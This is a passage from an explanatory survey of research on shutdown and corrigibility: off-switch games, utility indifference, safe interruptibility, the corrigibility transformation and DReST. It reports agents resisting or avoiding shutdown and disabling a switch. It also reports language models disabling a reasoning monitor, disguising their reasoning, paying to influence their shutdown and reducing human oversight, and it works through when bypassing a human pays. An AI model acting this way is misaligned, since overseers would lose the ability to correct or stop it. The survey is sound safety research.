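Δ equals the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases and the expected loss from the bad ones. Here these are 6 and 4, so Δ is 4. As long as the agent gives some probability to both good and bad cases, it does strictly better by leaving the switch working and has no reason to switch itself off.

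The proof requires that a stop depend on U. If a loose wire cut the power half the time regardless of the pad, waiting would yield 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the agent would do better to bypass the switch. An agent that treats the human as a random part of its environment is in the same position, which is why ordinary learners can learn to avoid interruption. The repeated game with learned oversight also has a shared reward, but Overman and Bayati note that it doesn't rely on the agent being uncertain about what the human wants.

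### How much human error the agent tolerates

Now suppose the pilot makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever choice is right. Waiting then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Waiting yields more than the 2 from acting only if e is below 0.4. If the agent has better information and is 90% sure of the pad, acting yields 8 and waiting yields 9 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.1.

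| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 20% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 1% |

The agent tolerates less human error as it becomes more certain. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large and the agent leans towards acting, it defers if the human is less likely than the agent to make a mistake. This is similar to how the handover rule compares their competence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think ignoring the human is sometimes right. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

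But the comparison uses the agent's estimate of its own accuracy, so an overconfident agent still defers too rarely, as it does under joint credit. An underconfident agent defers too often. If it is right 90% of the time but estimates 60%, it waits for a human who errs 30% of the time, and it earns 6 instead of the 8 it would earn by acting on its own. A designer therefore can't make an agent both safe and useful just by adding doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from added doubt grows when the agent has more actions to choose from, because it also has to pick the right one to propose.

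The two kinds of human error also have different effects. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. In simplified notation, their result is

value of waiting = P(good) × (1 − f) × G − P(bad) × m × L,

where f is the chance that the human stops a good action, m is the chance that the human allows a bad one, and G and L are the average gain and loss. (Their theorem has a misprint in the last term, which its proof corrects.)

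An agent that is 90% sure the landing is good expects 8 from acting. If the pilot never stops a good landing but misses a fraction m of bad ones, waiting yields 9 − m, which is at least 8 even if the pilot misses every bad landing. If the pilot catches every bad landing but stops one good one in five, waiting yields only 7.2. A confident agent therefore has a reason to bypass a supervisor who stops too many good landings, but not one who only misses bad ones. This is awkward for safety, because people supervising something dangerous are often meant to stop it when in doubt.

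Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

chance of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the human errs about 45% of the time when the outcome is worth 1 or −1, 12% when it is worth 10 or −10, and 2% when it is worth 20 or −20. The agent that is 90% sure would bypass this human at stakes of 10 but wait at stakes of 20. This pattern is reassuring if the model is right, but a decision with high stakes may also be complicated, and then people could make more mistakes.

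If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ²S − |μ|C,

where S is how fast, on average, the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the chance that the human overturns the agent's best guess. With a perfectly rational human and a mean of 2, Δ is about 3.1 when σ is 10 but less than 0.01 when σ is 1. Waiting is still the best choice in the second case, but a tiny penalty for consulting the human would reverse that.

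### Obeying people who make mistakes

Perhaps an agent shouldn't obey every order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) say that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. At each step in their model, the human gives an order, and the agent infers what the human wants from all the orders so far before deciding whether to follow the latest one.

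One study compares the agent's expected reward with what it would have earned by following every order. If the agent has a correct model of the human, its best policy never does worse than blind obedience, and the two are equally good only if the human makes no mistakes. In the study's simulations, the agent became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best one. Its advantage over blind obedience was eventually largest with the most error-prone humans, but it also took longest to learn what those humans wanted.

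The agent can do worse than one that always obeys if its model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a pilot orders a longer approach because it is quieter, but the agent's model includes only time and fuel. The longer approach takes more time and more fuel, so no weighting of the two makes it the best choice, and the agent treats a sensible order as a mistake. In the simulations, agents with missing features were less obedient than they should have been. Agents with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than agents that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

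Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The agent obeys all of the first several orders and tests whether its model could explain each one on its own. It usually can, because some set of preferences makes the order the best choice. If it often can't, the model is probably missing a feature, and the agent goes on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this agent did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

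This partly answers the objection about imperfect people, since an agent can improve on bad orders and still fall back on obeying when its model fits badly. But all of these humans were simulated, and their mistakes followed the kind of formula the agent's model assumed.

### Errors the agent does not allow for

The purpose of an off switch is to stop an agent when something has gone wrong, which may include the agent's model of what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that the incentive to defer can then disappear. His agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth

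2 − 52θ,

where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one agent out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent calculates 2 + 52θ and values the risky action at 2 or 54.

The faulty agent values the risky action above the safe one whatever θ is, so nothing it learns from the human can change its choice. It values shutdown at 0, also below the risky action, so it ignores an order to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the result is −50. These cases lower the average by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

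The agent is uncertain about θ, but not about the formula that contains θ. Suppose it thought there was a 10% chance that the formula had the wrong sign, and expected humans to order shutdown by accident 0.5% of the time. A shutdown order would then raise its estimated probability of danger from 5% to about 91%, and it would shut down. This works only for errors the designer thought to include. Carey argues that reasoning about every possible error is intractable, and that the approximations a real system needs could contain errors of their own.

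The trial period that Milli and colleagues suggest can fail in the same way. Carey imagines an agent that records two actions, one better than the other, as the same action. During the trial the human always orders the better one, so the agent's predictions look perfect. The agent then takes control and performs the worse one every time.

If the designer instead hard-codes the agent to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action first and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which raises the average result to 0.9. But if the faulty agent can avoid the place where the switch works, it does, and the average is negative again. Carey also tries rewarding the agent for shutdown, including by *utility indifference*, which gives it the reward it would have expected from continuing. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify, and that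 the agent should have no incentive to remove it.

Some later designs give the stop command a value of its own. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the agent uncertain about the task but treats the command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a test of whether the switch would still turn the agent off if the agent waited and the human gave the command. In such designs, an error in the task's reward should do less damage, but the part that protects the switch still has to be correct.

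### Repeated decisions and costly answers

The basic game ends after one action, so an agent that shuts down gives up no later rewards. Suppose instead that there are ten rounds and two possible actions. The human rejects the first action by switching the agent off, which leaves nine rounds. There is a 0.6 chance that the second action is worth 10 each time the agent takes it. If the agent ignores the order to shut down, proposes the second action in the next round and continues only if the human approves, it can expect 0.6 × 9 × 10 = 54, compared with 0 for shutting down.

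The problem is that the human can reject an action only by switching the agent off. If the human can also reject an action and leave the agent on, a rational human will choose shutdown only when nothing else the agent could do would be worthwhile. The agent then has no reason to ignore the order. However, the human now has to judge the agent's whole future, which is harder than judging one action, and a mistake matters more. If a mistaken shutdown loses 90 and a correct one prevents a loss of 10, the agent does better to ignore shutdown orders when more than 10% of them are mistaken.

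Repeated play also gives the agent time to learn from other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the human's decision being the only source of information about U. In the first example, waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time yields 5. If the agent could bypass the switch, learn the right pad from a reliable map and then decide, it would earn 6.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that if an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction, the human's power to stop it only lowers its expected result. Such an agent might gain by influencing people never to use the switch, without harming them or disabling anything. The off-switch game leaves this out because its agent cannot affect the human's judgement. Clark's argument here is purely theoretical, and he accepts that people dispute how often AI systems hold their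 goals this way.

Penalizing the agent for consulting the human lowers the human error rate it tolerates, as in the earlier model of helpers who give wrong answers. Here each point of penalty lowers the limit by ten percentage points. For an agent that is 95% sure, a penalty of 0.5 is enough to remove the advantage of deferring even to a perfect human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a version in which deferring carries a penalty, and an agent with no uncertainty then does better not to defer even to a fully rational human.

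Users would want some of this, since nobody could fly the lander with an agent that asked for approval at every step. In a longer task, acting without asking and bypassing the off switch are also separate choices, although the basic game treats them as one. An agent could make routine corrections without asking and still stop when told to. That is weaker than always deferring but much safer than disabling the switch, and the burden of asking gives the agent no reason to ignore an order it has already received.

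### What each side knows

In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows, and also knows U. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) give each side some information the other lacks. They find that an agent may then do better by bypassing a perfectly rational human, even though both have the same reward and consultation is free.

In their main example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit only version 1.0 or only version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code at once, ask the user whether to run it, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Running the code is worth:

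| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

The −5 is for crashing the computer. The −1 is for code that fails without doing much harm.

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of 3 or −5, which averages −1, so the user says no. A user with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or 5, which averages 2, so the user says yes. Over the four equally likely cases, the average is

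(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. The user answers as before. The average becomes

(3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75,

which is the best they can do without exchanging more information. The gain comes from the case where version 1.0 code meets a version 1.0 computer. The user would have refused that code for fear of a crash, but the assistant knows that this code can't cause one.

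Garber and colleagues show that the assistant may defer less when the user knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks if the user knows only the first digit of the version. If the user knows the full version number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average rises from 1 to 4/3. They also prove that giving the assistant less information can make it defer less. The effect can occur even when the human draws no conclusions from being asked, whereas such conclusions were crucial in Tong's warehouse example.

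Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the user may be a problem even though the assistant does it only when this raises the payoff the two share, because that payoff may leave out some of what the user cares about. A user might accept a lower average payoff to have the final say over their own files, and the payoff doesn't include the value of that control. The researchers also say they don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

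The conflict disappears if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed. In the file example, it only has to say which version the code is for. The user then approves the code when the versions match and refuses it otherwise, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant can always ask. Partial communication does not reliably remove the conflict. The paper's full version, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), constructs cases in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

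## Rewards that leave the agent nothing to gain from staying in control

If an agent earns as much after a stop as it would have by continuing, it has no reason to avoid the stop. In the rule for when a detour is worthwhile, q(V − Z) > d, the left side is zero whenever Z equals V, so the agent won't give up even a little reward to get around the human. Unlike the off-switch game, this design doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goal, or the goal to be a good one.

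### Paying the stopped agent what it would have earned

*Utility indifference*, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, adds a correcting payment to the agent's reward. The payment varies so that shutdown is always worth exactly as much to the agent as staying on. In the earlier example, the agent could earn 1 on each of ten steps, but a human stopped it at the start half the time, so the direct route was worth 5 and the detour 8. With utility indifference, a stop at the start pays 10, so the direct route is worth

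0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10,

and the agent goes straight. It also gains nothing by causing a stop, which is the problem with a flat bonus.

The payment must equal the reward the agent could still earn by continuing. If the human stops the agent after four steps, when it has earned 4 and could still earn 6, the right payment is 6. If the designer pays 10 instead, the agent ends with 14 and has a reason to get itself stopped. If the designer pays 4, the agent ends with 8 and again has a reason to avoid being stopped. Any error in estimating the remaining reward creates an incentive of the same size.

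An agent that is exactly indifferent acts as if nobody could stop it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that it therefore has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. Suppose the wire to the switch comes loose and fixing it takes one step. If the agent expects a reward of 10 for leaving the wire alone and 9 for fixing it, it leaves the wire alone. Such an agent doesn't meet the definition of "corrigible" that Soares and colleagues gave when they introduced the term in 2015. That definition, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, includes a tendency to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break.

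Carey and Everitt (2023) add further requirements, which they call *shutdown instructability*. Hudson (2026) summarises them in *Corrigibility Transformation*. The agent should shut down when asked, keep the human informed enough to ask for a shutdown when one would help, and ensure that the shutdown itself does no harm. Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to do the second or third. If only the robot's camera shows a worker around the corner, and sending the picture takes a step, the robot again gets 9 for sending it and 10 for not sending it, so it doesn't send it.

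The human's skill also no longer affects the agent's reward. When the pilot takes over the lander, the agent receives the 70 it would have earned, whether the pilot lands 90% of the time or always crashes. Asking the pilot to take over reduces this to 65 because of the usual penalty of 5, so the agent never asks. The agent no longer resists handovers, but it has a reason to offer one only under a reward with joint credit, where a handover to the good pilot is worth 85.

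### Interruptions that the learning rule ignores

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study how the agent learns from its reward, without changing the reward. In *safe interruptibility*, the human interrupts the agent by temporarily replacing its policy with another. Whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning rule.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) for each action and move it towards a target after every step:

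Q-learning target = R + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

Sarsa target = R + γ × (Q-value of the action that comes next)

Suppose a corridor leads to a junction where going straight is worth 10. Half the time, the human makes the agent turn into a side aisle, which is worth 0. Q-learning values entering the corridor at 10, because the best action at the junction is worth 10 however often the human prevents it. Sarsa values it at 5, because it averages over what actually happens. If a detour is worth 8, the Q-learner still goes through the corridor, but the Sarsa learner takes the detour. A modified Sarsa avoids learning to take the detour by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in its update target, instead of the action the human imposed.

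This works only if the agent's records treat the interruption as a choice of action. If the human ends the episode at the entrance half the time, both methods treat the ending as part of how the corridor works, and both learn a value of 5. The Rainbow agent in the off-switch grid was similarly sensitive to which move it recorded. Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied the more general case where something modifies the agent's actions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) groups their work with Orseau and Armstrong's as ways to build agents that don't resist such changes, and notes that shutting down can be one of the imposed actions.

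Thornley and colleagues object that safe interruptibility doesn't work with policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy according to the reward that follows. A2C, the agent that learned to press the button in the off-switch grid, uses such a method. Thornley and colleagues add that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent might still generalise badly and resist later. Hudson objects that safe interruptibility also requires the states to leave out both the agent itself and the shutdown signals. That is easy to arrange in a small grid, but a capable agent would probably notice an operator reaching for the switch.

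### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's own design gives the agent a free way to refuse a stop, and then pays it as though it had refused. The *corrigibility transformation* turns an existing reward into a new one in four steps:

1. The designer splits every action into two versions. One refuses any request to stop or to change the agent's goal, and the other accepts it.
2. The agent predicts how much each action would earn under the original reward if it refused all such requests.
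3. It receives that prediction as its reward when it picks the action, before carrying it out. Later rewards don't count.
4. If it picked the accepting version, it also receives a small bonus, δ.

In symbols,

reward for a, refusing = Q(s, a, refusing)

reward for a, accepting = Q(s, a, refusing) + δ.

With the ten-step agent and δ = 1, the values are:

| Choice | Original reward | Transformed reward |
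|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept a stop | 5 | 11 |
| Take the detour, refuse a stop | 8 | 8 |
| Take the detour, accept a stop | 8 | 9 |

The agent has no reason to take the detour, because it could go straight and refuse without penalty. Giving the same reward for accepting removes the advantage of refusing, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anybody asks, so it gains nothing by provoking a request. Since it can be willing to stop on any route, the bonus doesn't change which route is best.

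The original reward can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't value the survival of the goal for its own sake. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that removing the possibility of a requested change would never alter the agent's best actions. Until the first request arrives, the agent also scores as well on the original reward as an agent pursuing that reward directly. An extended version penalises the agent for creating other agents that aren't corrigible, but it assumes a known list of the actions that create them.

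The proof covers only cases where preventing shutdown lowers the agent's reward. If two routes are equally long and one disables the switch, the agent has no reason to prefer the other, so Hudson advises designers to make disrupting the switch at least slightly reduce its reward. That doesn't help when disabling the switch saves effort. If the straight route runs over the switch's cable and going around takes two extra steps, the agent drives over the cable because it earns 10 that way and 8 by going around. Hudson acknowledges that an agent could prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and proposes combining the method with incentives for cautious behaviour.

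The agent also has to learn what it would earn by refusing. Hudson suggests that, during training, a request should take effect only some of the time, even when the agent chooses an action that accepts it. This is harmless in a simulator, but with a real machine it means building an agent that can ignore its off switch and sometimes letting it do so.

The transformation doesn't change how the agent ranks its actions, so it preserves any existing reason to hand over control but adds no new one. Under own-success credit, flying on is worth 70 to the lander's agent and calling the pilot is worth 0. With δ = 1, these values become 71 and 1, so the agent allows a takeover but never offers one. Under joint credit, 70 and 85 become 71 and 86, and the agent calls the pilot as before. Potential-based shaping also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

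### Tests of the transformation

Hudson first used a grid based on the off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues. The agent earns 32 for reaching a goal, discounted by 0.95 per step, and has to cross two tiles that each trigger a shutdown 90% of the time. One tile stands for a proper shutdown request, which the agent can refuse. The other stands for an improper request, which the agent can avoid only by pressing a button that disables the tile. A second button disables the proper tile. The agent should disable the improper tile but accept a shutdown from the proper one.

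Five kinds of agent trained with 64 random seeds each. One had the ordinary reward, two had an added bonus for shutting down on request, one couldn't refuse, and one had the transformed reward with δ = 8. These are the results when only the proper tile was active:

| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the tile | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 7.8% | 85.9% | 0% | 89.1% |
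| Shutdown bonus of 2 | 7.8% | 84.4% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Shutdown bonus of 128 | 9.4% | 82.8% | 0% | 89.1% |
| Unable to refuse | 1.6% | 0% | 79.7% | 70.3% |
| Transformed reward | 92.2% | 0% | 0% | 7.8% |

Since the tile sends a request only 90% of the time, the transformed agent accepted essentially every request. When both tiles were active, it accepted 89.1% of the time, and when neither was, it always reached the goal. The agent that couldn't refuse usually disabled the tile first, which illustrates why hard-coded obedience isn't enough.

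With a bonus of 128, the agents mostly refused shutdown and went on to the goal, even though crossing the tile and accepting would have earned about 0.9 × 128 = 115 on average, far more than the goal. The best policy would have been to step back onto the tile until a request came, which is the shutdown-seeking that a plain bonus invites. The agents had started from demonstrations in which every shutdown request was refused, and then trained for only 1,024 episodes, so they had probably not learned how much the bonus was worth. The transformed agent receives its bonus at every step, which makes it much easier to learn. The results in the table support the transformation as a training method, but they don't show what happens when an agent has fully learned a plain bonus.

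An agent whose goal is to be shut down could, in theory, be dangerous. Thornley and colleagues warn that it might behave badly on purpose to get shut down, or try to make sure that nobody could ever turn it back on.

Hudson's second grid tests a change of goal. The agent earns 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it has a 90% chance of triggering a request to switch to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. In the grids with the most fruit, agents with the ordinary reward picked 7.8 supervised fruits each and refused nearly every request. The agent that couldn't refuse picked only 0.33, so it had learned to avoid the supervisor, and this reduced the amount of ripe fruit it picked by a third. The transformed agent accepted 97.7% of requests.

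An agent given a bonus of 64 for each accepted change did almost as well in those grids, at 96.4%, but fell to 74.4% where fruit was scarce, compared with 95.0% for the transformation. Hudson writes in the main text that this agent often ignored nearby ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit, so that it would be updated sooner, but writes in the appendix that it didn't. In the grids with the most fruit, the two agents took almost the same time to be updated, 2.19 and 2.18 steps, which gives little sign that the agent with the bonus was rushing.

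The last test used three language models and coding problems that they could solve only by cheating. The instructions warned each model that a monitor would read its reasoning and block its code from running if the model intended to cheat. The models had access to a command that disabled the monitor, and they used it 73% of the time. When the instructions included the transformation, the rate fell to 1%, and the models' attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. But these instructions told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop shows that the models followed a direct order. Hudson suggests training a language model on the transformed reward as a next step, which would be a better test.

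### Rewarding varied run lengths

An agent also has no reason to resist shutdown if it doesn't care how long it runs. Thornley and colleagues call a complete run, from the start until shutdown, a *trajectory*, and they want the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Among four-step runs, for example, it should prefer those in which it collects more coins, but it should have no preference between running for four steps and running for eight. They say an agent prefers an option if it reliably picks it, and has no preference if it picks at random.

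Their reward for producing this behaviour is called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and choosing a length that it has already chosen often reduces the reward. For collecting a coin of value c in run number i, the agent earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length.

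In their main example, a run normally lasts four steps, but a button adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Dividing by m makes either coin worth 1 before the discount. With λ = 0.9, an agent that collects the best coin each time earns:

| Run | Always short | Alternating, starting short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
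| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 |

In the second run, for example, the agent has already chosen a short run once, so the exponent for choosing one again is 1 − 1/2 and the reward is 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.95. It hasn't chosen a long run yet, so the exponent for a long run is −1/2 and the reward is about 1.05. Over the 64 runs used in training, always choosing the same length earns only about 19 in total.

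The agent can't learn to alternate because it can't see or remember which lengths it chose before. The best it can do is choose at random with equal odds each time, which earns at least 64 on average over the 64 runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

Two scores measure how close an agent comes:

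Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins in a run of length l / most coins possible in that length)

P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an even split, 0.72 for a split of 80 to 20, and 0 if the agent always picks the same length. If an agent splits its runs evenly but collects a coin worth 1 instead of 2 in the short runs, its Usefulness is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

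Thornley and colleagues trained ten simple agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. The DReST agents scored 0.995 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness. The ordinary agents scored 0.20 and 0.94, and nearly always pressed the button. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

A designer who uses DReST outside a grid won't know m exactly, so the researchers also tested the reward without dividing by m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when the best coin available at one length was worth ten times the best at the other. A rough estimate of m may therefore be good enough.

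### From random choices to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with no preference between run lengths won't spend effort to change its odds of being shut down. Such an agent picks at random between run lengths in training, where it can choose the length with certainty. It would hardly be safe if it also chose at random whether to delay its shutdown after training, but they reply that it can then usually only change the odds of shutdown, and that doing so takes effort. An agent that made this effort would be like a person who freely decides to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to have the coin weighted.

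The argument leads to a decision rule that adds up an option's values across all possible run lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent that leaves the switch alone has an even chance of a short run worth 10 or a long run worth 20. Tampering with the switch makes the long run 90% likely but lowers both values by 1.

| | Leaves the switch alone | Tampers with it |
|---|---|---|
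| Value if the run is short | 10 | 9 |
| Value if the run is long | 20 | 19 |
| Expected value | 15 | 18 |
| Sum that the rule compares | 30 | 28 |

An agent that follows the rule leaves the shutdown switch alone, whereas one that maximises expected value tampers with it. The rule depends on several assumptions. One is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for each run length and better for some. Thornley and colleagues call their full argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

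Hudson objects that such an agent gives far too much weight to a tiny chance of staying on after a shutdown order. Suppose the order arrives while a robot is carrying a load, and there is one chance in a thousand that the robot will stay on anyway. Setting the load down is worth 10 either way. Continuing to carry it is worth 5 if the robot shuts down and 20 if it doesn't. The rule adds the two values for each action, which gives 20 for setting the load down and 25 for carrying it. The robot therefore keeps carrying the load, although the expected value of doing so is only about 5, compared with 10 for setting it down.

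In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard methods, PPO and A2C, then tested them on 200 grids with new designs.

| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
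| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were less useful than ordinary agents on the training grids but more useful on new grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices keep an agent from fitting the training grids too closely. A Neutrality of about 0.75 would correspond to a split of roughly 79 to 21 if the agents were equally neutral in every grid.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task with five answer choices. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best short run 564 times, the best long run 436 times, and never another option. Another 100 questions offered a way to earn more by influencing a human overseer and reducing oversight. The model trained with an ordinary reward chose this option 91% of the time, and the DReST model chose it 47% of the time.

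Cullen and colleagues present this as a test of whether DReST makes a model easier to shut down. The result is clearly an improvement, but 47% is close to what a coin toss would produce. The theory predicts that a neutral agent will reliably refuse to give anything up for influence over its shutdown, so the model may have carried over the random choice but not the restraint that was supposed to follow.

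Newer results are more encouraging. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by giving them chances to pay to influence when they would be shut down. According to the paper's summary, DReST training reduced Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of questions on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. However, the trained models still paid quite often. At a probability of 0.30, a model with five independent opportunities would pay at least once 83% of the time.

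### The price of neutrality

Thorstad argues that DReST makes agents much worse at their work, and that the Usefulness score misses this because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Suppose a short run can bring in 2 coins and a long one 200. An ordinary agent collects 200 and a DReST agent collects 101 on average, yet both get a Usefulness score of 1. The loss has no upper limit, because the long run could be worth any amount more than the short one.

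He compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument against paying taxes, which says that you shouldn't pay because, whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you don't. The argument ignores that paying affects whether you go to jail. Similarly, a neutral agent makes the most of its run, however long it is, and ignores that it could have made the run longer.

Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their score differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because rewarding the total number of coins would train the agent to prefer long runs, which is what they want to prevent. They also argue that in the wider world a neutral agent would pursue its goals like someone who is certain they can't change their chance of dying at any moment, and who can still get a lot done. They plan to test this. Until they do, it's hard to say how much usefulness would be lost,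 which depends largely on what counts as the end of a run. If a flat battery counts, a neutral robot has no reason to spend time recharging just to keep working. The loss should be smaller if only a human's order counts.

Thorstad also doubts that this sacrifice is necessary. He discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) warned language models that they would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems. Three of the thirteen models avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), explaining how to comply eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance. He also concludes that an agent with some concern for people would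 treat an urgent request to stop as evidence of danger, as in the off-switch game.

DReST's designers intend it for agents without that concern. They describe it as a backstop for cases where training has produced the wrong goals, and argue that run length is easier to reward correctly than good behaviour in general. So the disagreement is partly about how likely such agents are. If training usually produces agents that respond to reasons for stopping, DReST reduces performance for little benefit. But clearer instructions won't help with any agents that don't respond to those reasons, and these are the agents that matter most.

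DReST has a more specific problem with handovers to a better human, because it removes the competence gap from the reward. If each handover counts as the end of the agent's run and the lander's agent gets joint credit, handing over now is worth 85 and flying on is worth 70. DReST divides each value by the most that the agent could earn in a run of that length, so both become 1. The agent then hands over half the time, whether the pilot is excellent or hopeless. With the excellent pilot, the team averages 77.5, compared with 85 for an agent that always hands over.

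### Ranking the rewards

None of these designs rewards the agent for keeping the switch working or the human informed. A designer could add rewards for both, but the task reward can outweigh them. If disabling the switch carries a penalty of 1,000, an agent that can gain 1,001 in extra task reward by disabling it will do so. When the task reward has no upper limit, no fixed penalty is large enough to prevent this.

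Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps five rewards separate and ranks them: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the surroundings and, last, doing the task. The task reward is bounded, and the weights are far enough apart that a higher-ranked reward always takes priority.

If each safety reward is either 0 or 1 and the task reward lies between 0 and 1, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because each is larger than all the lower ones combined. An agent that disables the switch loses 8 and can gain at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 from the rewards ranked below it. But if the reward for preserving the switch can take values in between, an action that makes the switch 5% less reliable loses only 0.4, and a gain of more than 0.4 in the task reward would outweigh that. The designer therefore also has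 to decide the smallest violation that counts and set the weights accordingly.

The ranking covers two of the things that indifference omits. The ten-step agent would spend a step reconnecting the loose wire, and it would have to answer truthfully if the operator asked about the worker around the corner. It would also give up control when ordered to, even to a pilot who flies worse than it does. Without an order, whether it offers control to a better pilot still depends on whether the lowest-ranked reward counts the pilot's landings.
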